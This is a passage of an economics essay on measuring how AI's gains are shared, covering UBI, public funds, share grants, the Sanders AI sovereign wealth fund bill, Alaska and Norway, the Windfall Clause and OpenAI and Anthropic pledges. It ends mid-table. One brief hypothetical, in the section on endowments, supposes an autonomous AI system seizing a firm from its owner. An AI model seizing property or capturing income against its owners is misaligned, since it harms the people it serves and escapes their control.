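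Suppose ten households live beside a fully automated firm that earns 1,000 a year and is worth 20,000. One household owns the firm. Nobody has a job, and the other nine households have no income or wealth.

The households could share half of the firm in four ways. With a tax-funded UBI, the government takes half the profit and pays each household 50, including the owner's. With a public fund, the government holds half the shares and splits the dividends equally. With a share grant, a simple form of UBC, each household receives a twentieth of the firm in its own name. With free services, the firm spends half its profit on services worth 50 to each household.

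| | No sharing | UBI | Public fund | Share grant | Free services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's income | 1,000 | 550 | 550 | 550 | 500 |
| Income of each other household | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Income Gini | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Consumption Gini | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Household-wealth Gini | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90, or 0.45 if households are credited with the fund | 0.45 | 0.90 |
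| Owner's share of the votes | 100% | 100% | 50% | 55% | 100% |

The table assumes that the firm pays out all its profit, that households spend everything they receive, and that sharing ownership doesn't change what the firm earns. When one household is rich and the other nine are equally poor, the Gini is the rich household's share of the total minus one tenth. If the owner receives 550 of the 1,000, the Gini is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. The capital share is 100% in every column, so it doesn't show how widely ownership is shared.

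Income data alone would show no sharing from the free services, even though the nine households consume as much as they would with a UBI. But the consumption figure depends on how much they value the services. If each household would have paid only 10 for its services, the consumption Gini would be 0.75.

Statisticians usually leave government assets out of household wealth, so under a public fund the original owner's measured wealth is 10,000 and everyone else's is zero. If they instead credited each household with a tenth of the fund, the owner would have 11,000 and the others 1,000 each, the same as under the share grant.

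They could treat the UBI in the same way. A permanent right to 50 a year is worth 1,000 at a 5% return, and a buyer who expected the tax to last would pay only 10,000 for the firm. Counted this way, the UBI produces a wealth Gini of 0.45 too. The wealth Ginis of the UBI and the share grant differ only because shares count as wealth and a claim on next year's budget does not. That convention makes sense if shares are harder to take away, but the Gini does not measure whether they are.

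Measuring voting power gives a different ranking. After the share grant, the owner has 55% of the firm, the half he kept plus a twentieth, so he wins every majority vote even if the other nine households vote their 45% against him. If the grant left him out, he would still have 50% and need only one of the nine to side with him. A fund that votes as a block can veto anything he proposes. Trammell and Ho rank UBC above a sovereign wealth fund for the control it gives people, but in this case the fund limits the owner more.

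The policies also have different effects when the firm's profit changes. If profit doubles to 2,000 and the UBI stays at 50, the income Gini rises to 0.675. With the fund or the share grant, each household's payment doubles and the Gini remains 0.45. A fixed UBI is better for recipients when profit falls. At a profit of 500, the government can still just afford to pay everyone 50, whereas a shareholder with a twentieth of the firm gets 25.

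A capability measure would depend on details that the table leaves out. With any of the three cash policies, a household can decide whether to spend on medicine or rent, which it can't do with free services. With the share grant, it could also sell its stake for 1,000, which equals 20 years of payments, and start a project. With the public fund, households might gain a say in what the firm makes if they can elect or dismiss the fund's managers. None of the four policies gives anybody useful work to do.

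Life-satisfaction surveys would probably show little difference between the UBI, the fund and the share grant, since they pay the same. The logarithmic formula with *b* at 0.4 predicts that the owner loses about 0.24 points when his income falls from 1,000 to 550. The formula doesn't work for people who start with nothing, because zero has no logarithm, but it predicts a gain of 0.92 points for someone who goes from 5 to 50. People might feel safer with shares than with a UBI that politicians could cancel, and a survey could detect that feeling but not whether it was justified.

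### Endowments and incomes

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model a whole economy and measure inequality in endowments (the capital, skills and AI that people own) separately from inequality in disposable incomes.

In their model, production needs both thinking, which people or AI can supply, and physical capital, including computers and robots. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, hardware becomes the scarce input. Hardware owners' share of income then approaches 100%, while the shares going to human work and AI software approach zero. Inequality in endowments comes to depend only on who owns the hardware.

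Income inequality also depends on taxes. If the country's own residents own all the capital and the government pays out the tax revenue equally, the formula for full automation becomes

*V*(income) = (1 − *τ*)² × *V*(capital income),

where *τ* is the tax rate on capital income and *V* is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, after dividing everyone's income by the average. Without sharing, the owner in the example has ten times the average income and the others have none, so the variance is 9. With a 50% tax and a UBI, he has 5.5 times the average and the others have half of it. The variance is 2.25, a quarter of what it was, as the formula predicts.

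A tax on the firm's profit doesn't change who owns its shares, so the tax rate doesn't appear in the formula for endowments. UBC spreads both the shares and the income they earn, so it lowers inequality in both endowments and incomes. A capital tax that funds a UBI lowers only income inequality. Growiec and colleagues find the same for a plan to auction permits for building robots and computers and pay the proceeds to citizens. A tax on AI services, such as a charge per token, would reduce income inequality only temporarily, because it applies to a shrinking share of income.

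At a tax rate of 100%, everyone in the example would receive 100 a year and the income Gini would be zero. One household would still own the firm and could decide what the firm did, even though it received no more income than the others. Growiec and colleagues suspect that owners in this position would evade the tax, move capital abroad, or lobby for a UBI that grew more slowly than profits. They call this speculation. If they are right, two countries with the same income Gini today could have very different income distributions in 20 years, and measuring endowments would give some warning.

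Their particular measure of endowments uses the variance of logarithms, which can't be calculated when some people own nothing. Nine of the ten households own nothing before the share grant, and some real households have no wealth or owe more than they own. A wealth Gini can at least be calculated when some households have zero wealth.

The paper also says that a UBI doesn't affect inequality until one specifies who pays for it, because adding the same sum to every income leaves the variance unchanged. That is true of incomes in dollars, but the paper's formula uses incomes relative to the average. If foreign donors gave each of the ten households 100, the variance of those relative incomes would fall from 9 to 2.25 without any tax.

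Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality among a country's residents may also fall, along with their total income, if foreigners or an autonomous AI system capture part of the income from capital. If an AI system took the firm from its owner, all ten households would be equal because none would have anything. Anyone using an inequality measure to judge who benefits therefore needs to report average income or consumption beside it.

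Public funds are hard to classify in this scheme because two funds could own the same companies and pay the same dividends but fall into different categories. In a footnote, Growiec and colleagues treat a fund that invests in AI companies and pays out the returns as a variant of UBI. They count a plan by the finance scholar Mark Garman, in which a public fund would issue equal "supershares" to everyone, as UBC.

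They also argue that people should not be able to sell or accumulate their UBC holdings, because the effect on income inequality would otherwise collapse. In the example, if the nine households sold their shares back to the original owner and spent the money, the income Gini would return to 0.90. But people can't fund a new project with a share they can't sell, and such a share resembles a Social Security claim, which wealth statistics exclude. A statistician could reasonably exclude these shares too and report a household-wealth Gini of 0.90 after the grant.

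All these calculations hold total output fixed. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) uses a model of 17 world regions in which companies can move and people can change how much they save. In the model, labour's share of American income falls ten times faster than on current trends. A UBI of $5,000 a year, funded by a progressive income tax or a value-added tax, makes the lowest-earning 76% of Americans considerably better off but lowers GDP by 2% to 3% by 2050. If the United States acts alone and funds the UBI with a corporate tax, companies leave and every group is worse off.

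Their version of UBC subsidises saving by workers under 35 and penalises early withdrawals. It benefits low-skilled Americans born between 1980 and 2009, but lowers GDP by 0.5% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. These results tell us little about a one-time transfer of existing shares, which would raise different problems. They show that two policies called UBC can have quite different effects, and that the total to be divided might not be 1,000 in every column of the table.

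### Half of the American AI industry

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the US Senate on 18 June. It would create a fund similar to the public fund in the example, but much larger. Any company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue would have to issue enough new shares to give the government half of its stock. The rule would cover data centres, AI chips and advanced robots as well as AI models. Companies with other businesses would have to separate those businesses from their AI business.

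Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or roughly $1,030 for each of about 340 million people. Each person's share of the fund would be worth about $20,600.

On an income measure, the change would be modest. The payments would amount to about 1.5% of Americans' disposable income. If everyone received the same amount and nothing else changed, payments of that size would lower an income Gini of 0.418 by about 0.006.

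The bill doesn't guarantee cash payments. It only authorises Congress to appropriate up to 5% of the fund's value each year, less running costs, and Congress could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead. Spending on free clinics would not raise anyone's disposable income, but it would add to a measure of consumption that includes public services.

The source of the money is also unclear, because the bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares. Sanders told reporters that company dividends would cover the payouts, but conceded that many AI firms are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. The companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion, because other shareholders own the other half. If the companies paid out 1% of their value, the fund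 would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per person, although the public's ownership share would still be 50%.

Household-wealth statistics would show a loss if companies issued new shares to give a government fund half their stock. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more, so someone with ten shares would go from owning 10% of the company to owning 5%. Statisticians would subtract the lost value from existing shareholders' wealth, but they wouldn't count the fund's shares as household wealth because the fund belongs to the government. Measured inequality would probably still fall somewhat, because the richest 1% own about half of all stock held by households.

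Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) asks whether diluting pension funds and retirement accounts would take from the same ordinary Americans the bill is meant to help. Counting each person's share of the fund as their own gives a rough answer. Someone with $30,000 of AI shares in a retirement account would lose $15,000 and gain a share of the fund worth $20,600. On Sanders's valuation, people with less than about $41,000 in the affected companies would gain more than they lost, and most Americans have far less than that. But they couldn't sell their share of the fund or draw on it in an emergency, and Congress might never pay them anything from it.

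### Seven people and half the votes

Control would change much more than income. Seven commissioners would cast all the fund's votes. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by congressional leaders. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commissioners would have to publish their votes at least quarterly.

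In the ten-household example, a fund with half the votes and an owner with the other half can each block the other. Most large companies have thousands of shareholders, so a holder with half the votes needs only one other shareholder's support to win. The commission would dominate most of these companies without a majority. Special share classes would offer founders little protection, since the bill gives the government half of every class. Read literally, the bill would require Anthropic to issue a second founders' share and a second trust share.

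An individual citizen would gain much less control than the fund would. She could vote for a president and senators, who choose commissioners for five-year terms. The commissioners then choose directors, who usually make up half of a board or less. But people who wanted to stop a particular use of AI would have a public body to lobby, which they don't have as customers.

The bill might also force a choice between control and income. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors could pursue these goals even against a company's financial interests. If they delayed a profitable but dangerous model, the fund's dividends might fall while the public became safer. A measure of income would record the lower dividends but not the improvement in safety.

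In *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund*, DeHaven (2026) objects to government ownership of AI companies because the government already regulates, taxes and buys from them, and compares a government owner to a referee with a financial stake in the teams. This is a serious problem for any measure that counts public votes as public control, because a government that depended on AI dividends might be slower to restrict the companies that paid them.

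American Action Forum adds that the same commission would have directors on the board of every major competitor. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate how these companies compete, but its directors would all have the same goals, so a court might struggle to tell whether they had coordinated or simply thought alike. The bill could also discourage new companies from growing. A firm with $199 million in AI sales would have good reason not to grow, and investors would expect to lose half of any firm that did.

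Axios also thinks the bill's definition of an AI company is far too wide, since it could cover Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, and doubts that large technology firms can separate their AI business from the rest. The objection about separating the businesses is hard to answer. But the model of Growiec and colleagues gives some support to Sanders's wide definition, because it predicts that the lasting profits will go to the owners of computers and robots. A fund that held only the companies that develop AI models could own half of an industry with a shrinking share of income.

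The bill's legality is uncertain too. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* argues that it would seize private property without the compensation the Constitution requires. In reply, LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. That decision supports collecting a tax in something other than money, but it doesn't settle whether a law that takes half of a company is still a tax. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says companies or shareholders may challenge such a law.

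Sanders told the Associated Press (2026) that the public would not lose money even if the AI bubble burst. He is right in the sense that the public would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the payments would lose income. The Washington Examiner values half the shares of the top seven AI companies at only about $2.5 trillion. A 5% payout from a fund of that size would be about $370 per person.

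BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill and no action since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. President Trump has also discussed public stakes in AI companies, and OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, but neither has suggested taking half.

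### Alaska and Norway

Sanders points to the funds in Alaska and Norway as models. DeHaven replies that both drew their money from oil and minerals that the government already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders's bill would take shares from private investors. That is a fair objection to how Sanders would fill his fund, but the two funds are still useful for seeing how statistics treat public ownership once a fund exists.

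| | Alaska | Norway | Sanders's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets per resident | About $120,000 | Over 3.5 million kroner | About $20,600 |
| Cash paid to each resident | $1,000 in 2025 | None | Up to about $1,030 a year |
| Who sets the payout | Legislature and governor | Parliament, guided by a 3% rule | Congress, up to 5% |
| Included in household wealth | No | No | No |

Alaskans voted to create their Permanent Fund in 1976, and the state has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The BEA counts the dividend as a transfer, so it adds to personal income. Census Bureau surveys ask about income only for people aged 15 and over, so they can miss the dividends of younger children. A couple with two small children receives four dividends, but a survey might record only two.

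A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the Alaskan fund's assets at over $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents. A 5% payout would give each resident about $6,000, but in 2025 they received $1,000. Most of what the state draws from the fund now pays for public services. Alaskans also benefit because the state has no income tax or general sales tax. Counting the full $120,000 as each resident's wealth would therefore exaggerate what they can spend, and counting only the dividend would understate how much they benefit from the fund.

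Politicians have repeatedly changed the size of the dividend. For decades the state followed a formula based on the fund's average earnings over five years. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker, facing a budget deficit after oil prices fell, vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, so residents received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that he had the power to do this because the dividend needs an appropriation like any other spending. Legislators and governors have argued over the amount nearly every year since.

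Alaska's dividend was $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off payment towards energy costs, then $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. It fell by 70% in three years while the fund's value rose. Alaskans owned the same fund throughout, so an ownership measure would not have shown the drop. The Sanders bill also relies on annual appropriations, so its payments could be cut in the same way.

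Alaska also provides evidence, which lottery studies and income trials can't, on what happens when everyone in a place receives the same payment. In a 2022 paper, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared employment in Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, though the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. One possible reason employment didn't fall is that people spent their dividends locally, which created work for others. The payment is far too small to show whether people would keep working if it replaced their wages.

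Some of the measured effects are on health and safety, which a capabilities index would include. Brett Watson, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer found that an extra $1,000 in dividends lowered a child's chance of being obese by as much as 4.5 percentage points. In another study, they found that police recorded 14% more substance-abuse incidents the day after the payment and 10% more over the next four weeks, partly offset by 8% less property crime. An income measure would show the same gain for every resident, however they spent the money.

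Norway's fund supports the general budget and pays no dividend to citizens. It was worth more than 20 trillion kroner in late 2025, and the government aims to spend about 3% of it in an average year. That is some 600 billion kroner, or around 107,000 for each of 5.6 million Norwegians. Disposable income includes the part of this spending that pays for pensions and other cash benefits. A measure of consumption that counts public services would also include the part spent on hospitals and schools.

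Statistics Norway calculates household wealth mainly from tax records, which don't include anyone's share of the country's sovereign wealth fund. A couple with no savings has no wealth in these figures. Counting an equal share for every resident would credit them with about 7 million kroner and make Norway look far more equal. The couple could not sell this share, borrow against it or leave it to their children, so treating it like 7 million kroner in the bank would be misleading. But the country can pay for their health care and pensions from its own assets.

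Norway's parliament has been more restrained than Alaska's politicians. It adopted a guideline of 4% in 2001 and lowered it to 3% in 2017, when it expected smaller returns. The guideline isn't binding, and the government exceeded it during the pandemic in 2020. The greater restraint may be partly because Norwegians don't receive a yearly cheque that candidates can promise to double.

The fund invests only abroad, so Norwegians own small parts of the big American AI companies without having built one of their own. Its rules generally limit it to 10% of the votes in any listed company. It publishes how it votes, but it seldom has enough shares to decide an outcome alone. Norwegians therefore have a large claim on the profits of automation but very little control over its use. Sanders's bill would give Americans much more control than Norwegians have, though at least at first a much smaller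 claim per person.

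## What do existing commitments to share AI's gains measure?

Sanders's bill would take shares from AI companies by law, but companies could also make a windfall commitment, which is a promise to give away part of any extremely large gains from AI. The promise takes effect only when a measured event, called the trigger, occurs. Gains that don't set off the trigger stay with the company's owners.

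### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the most detailed design for sharing AI's gains. An AI company would sign a contract to pay a "distributor", a body that spends the money for the common good. Signing would be voluntary, but the contract would be binding.

The trigger compares a company's yearly profit, before income tax, with world output that year. A fixed dollar threshold would treat an ordinary profit as a windfall once the world was much richer. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch a schedule of rates like income tax brackets, and apply it to a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

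| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488 billion |

The company would pay just under 10% of its profit. In 2018 Apple's profit was about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. Saudi Aramco was the only company in the second bracket, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the third. The 1% rate is close to what large American companies already give to charity, and a company that paid it for some years would find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

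The total owed under the schedule depends on how concentrated profits are as well as on their size. If one company made profits equal to 9% of world output, it would owe about 1.6% of world output. If ten unrelated companies each made 0.9%, they would owe 0.08% in total, a twentieth as much, even though AI had produced the same total profit and perhaps put the same number of people out of work.

### Is the promise legal?

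Directors of an American company have duties to its shareholders, who might sue over a promise to give away half a trillion dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues think the clause would survive such a lawsuit in Delaware. Courts there rarely overrule directors who believe a gift will help the business, for example by attracting staff. But they do consider whether a gift is reasonable, using the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide.

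The payments could exceed that limit. But O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge a grant of stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million, and he later made over $5.3 billion from them.

For a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060, the estimated expected cost is $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. This estimate discounts future payments by multiplying them by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.08 billion, which a large technology company could still afford.

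The expected cost depends far more on the probability than on the discounting. A company with a one-in-five chance of the same windfall would face an expected cost of about $22 billion. The legal argument therefore weakens as the windfall becomes more likely, and companies become less willing to sign, as O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020. Shareholder duties are less of an obstacle for Anthropic and OpenAI because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also consider a public purpose.

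### Who would get the money?

O'Keefe and colleagues leave this mostly open. They want the spending to be effective, accountable, seen as legitimate by the public and acceptable to the companies. "Effective" could mean doing the most good per dollar anywhere in the world, perhaps by funding malaria clinics. It could also mean repairing the harm AI does, such as unemployment, perhaps by supporting accountants who have lost their jobs.

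They also ask whether states should get equal shares or shares proportional to their population. If $488 billion were split equally among ten billion people, each would get about $49. An equal split among 193 states would give each state about $2.5 billion, which is less than $2 for every Indian and roughly $250,000 for every citizen of Tuvalu.

One of their historical examples shows how much depends on who receives money on other people's behalf. In 1946 a mining company that had made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare there. The governor refused it because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

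### How the trigger can fail

Profit is what remains after costs, so a company that spends its gains on growth may never report a windfall. Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company has $3 trillion in revenue and $1 trillion in costs. Its $2 trillion profit is 2% of world output, so it owes $209 billion. If it spends another $1.9 trillion renting computers to train its next model, its profit falls to $100 billion and it owes nothing. Buying the computers would reduce the payment less, because only the value they lose each year counts as a cost. If they lost 30% of their value in the first year, the company would still owe $95 billion.

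This can happen without a company evading anything. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its share sale shows $417 billion in future leases of computing power and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

Moving profits abroad is an easier problem to solve. American companies have often delayed tax by keeping earnings in foreign subsidiaries, but the clause could cover every subsidiary's profits wherever it earned them. A signatory would also gain little by selling the AI to a company that hadn't signed, because the sale price would count as profit. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that other loopholes probably remain. For example, engineers could leave a signatory and build the same system at a new company that never signed.

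Gains that reach customers as low prices also don't trigger the clause. If competition pushes the price of AI services down to what they cost to run, the companies earn little, even if the services are worth a lot to users. That is good for users and arguably needs no clause, but a dismissed translator who can't pay her rent gets no payment. The clause could even discourage generosity at the margin. Anthropic gives nonprofits and scientific institutions discounts on Claude, and under the clause each dollar of discount would reduce the profit it owed money on.

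Finally, a company's owners can become enormously rich while it reports a loss. Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November 2026. With world output well over $100 trillion, it would owe nothing under the clause until its yearly profit passed $100 billion. According to Mowshowitz, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year, yet its accounts showed a loss of about $80 billion. Anthropic had issued investors notes whose value rose with its shares, and accountants treat a rise in what a company owes as a cost, so its reported profit fell as its prospects improved.

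O'Keefe and colleagues suggest market value as an alternative trigger, since directors can't easily push it down without angering shareholders. A company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. They also consider letting it pay in newly issued shares instead of cash, but the recipient would bear the risk that the shares fell.

### Would the clause act too late?

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated. A company that earned more than 1% of world output might have enough influence to overturn the clause or ignore it. It also argues that governments are unlikely to let a company grow so large. The US government broke up the Bell System, a telephone monopoly whose revenue in the 1970s was at most 0.4% of world output.

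These two points are in tension, since a company that governments can break up is not too powerful to be held to a contract. Together, though, they mean the clause can work only in the narrow range where a company is strong enough to keep its monopoly but too weak to escape its promise.

The article favors "predistribution", or giving people a stake before the gains arrive. Its suggestions include wider ownership of AI companies, shared computing power, better coverage of neglected languages, and internet connections for the billion or more people who lack them. Under the clause's schedule, a company with profits equal to 10% of world output would give away about 1.81% of world output, or 18% of its profits. The article misstates this as 1.81% of profits, which makes the clause look less generous than it is.

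O'Keefe and colleagues had already answered part of the objection. They present the clause as one tool for one unlikely situation and hope governments will use others too. They also argue that people negotiate better before anyone is very rich or very resentful. The Collective Intelligence Project accepts that redistribution may be necessary, so the two proposals are compatible. But the worry about power remains, because small payments below the 1% mark give a company practice in paying but do almost nothing to stop it from becoming dominant.

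### Sharing resources, access or proceeds

The Windfall Clause deals only with money. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) also covers sharing the resources needed to develop AI and access to finished systems. Each kind of sharing would need different statistics. For each, the table pairs a figure that would be easy to collect with one that would measure the benefit more directly.

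| What is shared | Examples | Easy to count | Closer to the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power, data, technical training | Computing hours delivered | Whether local developers can build and run their own systems |
| Access | Apps, open models, connections for programmers | Users, prices and languages | What people can do that they couldn't do before |
| Financial proceeds | Cash, shares in AI companies, a global fund | Dollars received | Changes in poverty or health, compared with similar places that got no money |

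What counts as success also depends on why someone is sharing. Dennis and colleagues find three motives: economic development, technological self-determination, and the strategic interests of leading states. If the United States supplied an African country with free American AI systems, it might count the country's reliance on them as a success, while a government that wanted to shape its own technology would count that reliance as a failure, even if the services were excellent.

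They also warn that benefit sharing may be redundant, because markets already spread AI quickly. A company that announced free access for ten million people should therefore get credit only for those who would otherwise have had no access or got it later.

Other problems wouldn't appear in these figures. Sharing capable systems could spread dangerous abilities, and a powerful state could pressure others by threatening to withdraw what it shares. A billion dollars given on condition that the recipient change its foreign policy would count the same in the dollar figures as a billion given freely.

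### OpenAI's proposals and its foundation

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses, according to The Decoder. Particle News reports that AI companies would provide part of the starting money and that the fund would pay its returns directly to citizens. The description would fit a fund of either $10 billion or $10 trillion, so Tech Policy Press is right to call the mechanisms vague.

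OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "early and exploratory" and offers them as a starting point for discussion. Its only firm commitment is a pilot programme of research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models.

The same proposals contain a trigger based on workers instead of companies. Once job losses from AI passed preset thresholds, unemployment benefits would expand, and so would wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay people lose when they move to a lower-paying job. The trigger would work even if no AI company made a profit. But statisticians would have to decide which job losses AI had caused, and people who kept their jobs at much lower wages would not be counted.

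In July, news reports described a more specific offer. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, relaying a Financial Times report, says Sam Altman wants every leading American AI developer to give 5% of its shares to a fund modelled on Alaska's. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, its 5% would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% of that value each year, each person would get roughly $6. If Anthropic also gave 5% of its shares, at its valuation when it listed, the yearly payout would be about $17 each.

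The talks were at an early stage, though OpenAI had first approached the White House more than a year before, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wasn't taking part. A deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and some investors dismissed the idea as a publicity stunt. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want insurance against regulation and competition. He also cites economists' warning that the US government, which runs a deficit, would have to borrow to invest. That is a fair objection to buying shares, but the government wouldn't need to borrow to accept them as a gift.

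As of late October, these plans had not been carried out. In *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, Hornstein expected some of the largest public pension plans to profit from the AI boom long before any of the planned funds existed.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, already owns part of OpenAI. AI Coachella Valley (2026), a local website, puts the foundation's stake at about 26%, worth roughly $220 billion at the March valuation. That is five times the stake OpenAI has discussed giving the government. But the size of the stake doesn't show how much the foundation spends each year or what the spending achieves.

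### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

Anthropic has supported what it calls "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", a form of universal basic capital that would give priority to people whose jobs AI may disrupt. Like OpenAI's fund, the accounts depend on a government adopting them.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to its Public Benefit Fund, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the fund has received 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. If the baseline is the $83 at which Anthropic first sold shares to the public, as TechCrunch reported, the next addition could come at about $124.50 a share.

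A trigger based on share price avoids the main weakness of a profit trigger, since Anthropic can't miss it merely by reinvesting its earnings. But the board doesn't have to add anything when the price reaches the trigger. The fund is also a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic still controls the shares. Anthropic mentions large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people as possible uses, but it hasn't said when the fund will pay anything out.

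About half of Anthropic's employees also take part in a donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. Most of these shares can't be sold or given away until next spring. Many may then go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which the donor recommends gifts to charities. The law sets no deadline for these funds to spend the money.

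Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares at nearly $80 billion, based on the last private share price in October. Less than a month later, Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued it at $112 billion, based on the IPO price. The pledge's estimated value had risen by about $32 billion, but charities had received none of that increase. In its filing, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

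The rest of the expected giving also moves with the share price. At about $95 a share, TechCrunch valued the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's matching shares at a combined $156 billion. Canelakes did the same calculation four days later, at $87.64 a share, and got $144 billion. Anthropic had also promised $50 million from separate money to Bay Area nonprofits, and the first $500,000 had gone to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local causes.

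### Payments and benefits

The table sets out these commitments and proposals as they stand in early December 2026.

| | What sets it off | What people would get | Who decides on recipients | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Profit above 0.1% of world output | Cash | A distributor | Binding on any company that signs |
| Public Wealth Fund | Not specified | Investment returns | Government, for all citizens | Idea |
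| 5% government stake | Probably an act of Congress | Dividends | Government | Reported talks |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing further, as it already owns the shares | Grants | The foundation | Existing holding |
| Anthropic's capital accounts | A government adopting them | Assets | Government | Idea |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Share price, for additions | Donations or direct payments | Anthropic | First 5% contributed, additions optional |
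| Employee matching | An employee's pledge | Gifts of shares | Employees | Terms set in company documents |
| Founders' pledge | The founders' own decision | Donations | The founders | Revocable |

The Windfall Clause and the employee programme measure wealth leaving the company. The founders' pledge concerns wealth that seven people have promised to give away, and the Public Benefit Fund so far measures only what Anthropic has set aside. The ownership proposals would record how much of the AI industry the public holds. OpenAI's job-loss threshold is the only trigger based on the people who might need help, and it measures their losses.

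None of the existing commitments measures what recipients gain. O'Keefe and colleagues come closest in principle, because they want the distributor to do as much good as possible with each dollar, but they leave it to others to define "good". A company could meet every term of its contract without anyone benefiting. If a distributor gave a government $1 billion for rural clinics and the government cut its own spending on them by the same amount, the company's accounts would show a $1 billion payment, but the clinics would treat no more patients than before.

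## Which measures should a commitment rely on?

A commitment to share AI's gains needs rules for when payments start, how large they are, and who gets them. It also needs a way to stop the payer from backing out and a way to check whether recipients' lives improve. A measure that suits one of these five purposes may be useless for another. For example, profit might help decide when a company should pay, but it doesn't measure whether anyone is healthier as a result.

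For each job, a good measure is one that outsiders can verify and the payer can't easily manipulate. It should also be available in time to act on, and it should be one that would remain meaningful if prices and work changed. The table rates measures on these criteria, and the ratings are judgements.

| Job | Measure | Can outsiders verify it? | Can the payer game it? | When is it available? | Still meaningful after full automation? |
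|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start payments | Company profit | Yes, from audited accounts | Easily, by spending more | Yearly | Yes |
| | Company's market value | Yes, if listed | With difficulty | Daily | Yes |
| | Labour share | Yes | Hardly | Quarterly | Only until it nears zero |
| Set their size | Ownership share | Yes, from the share register | By moving business to another firm | At once | Yes |
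| | Cost of basic needs, including housing | Yes | Hardly | Monthly | Yes, with an updated list |
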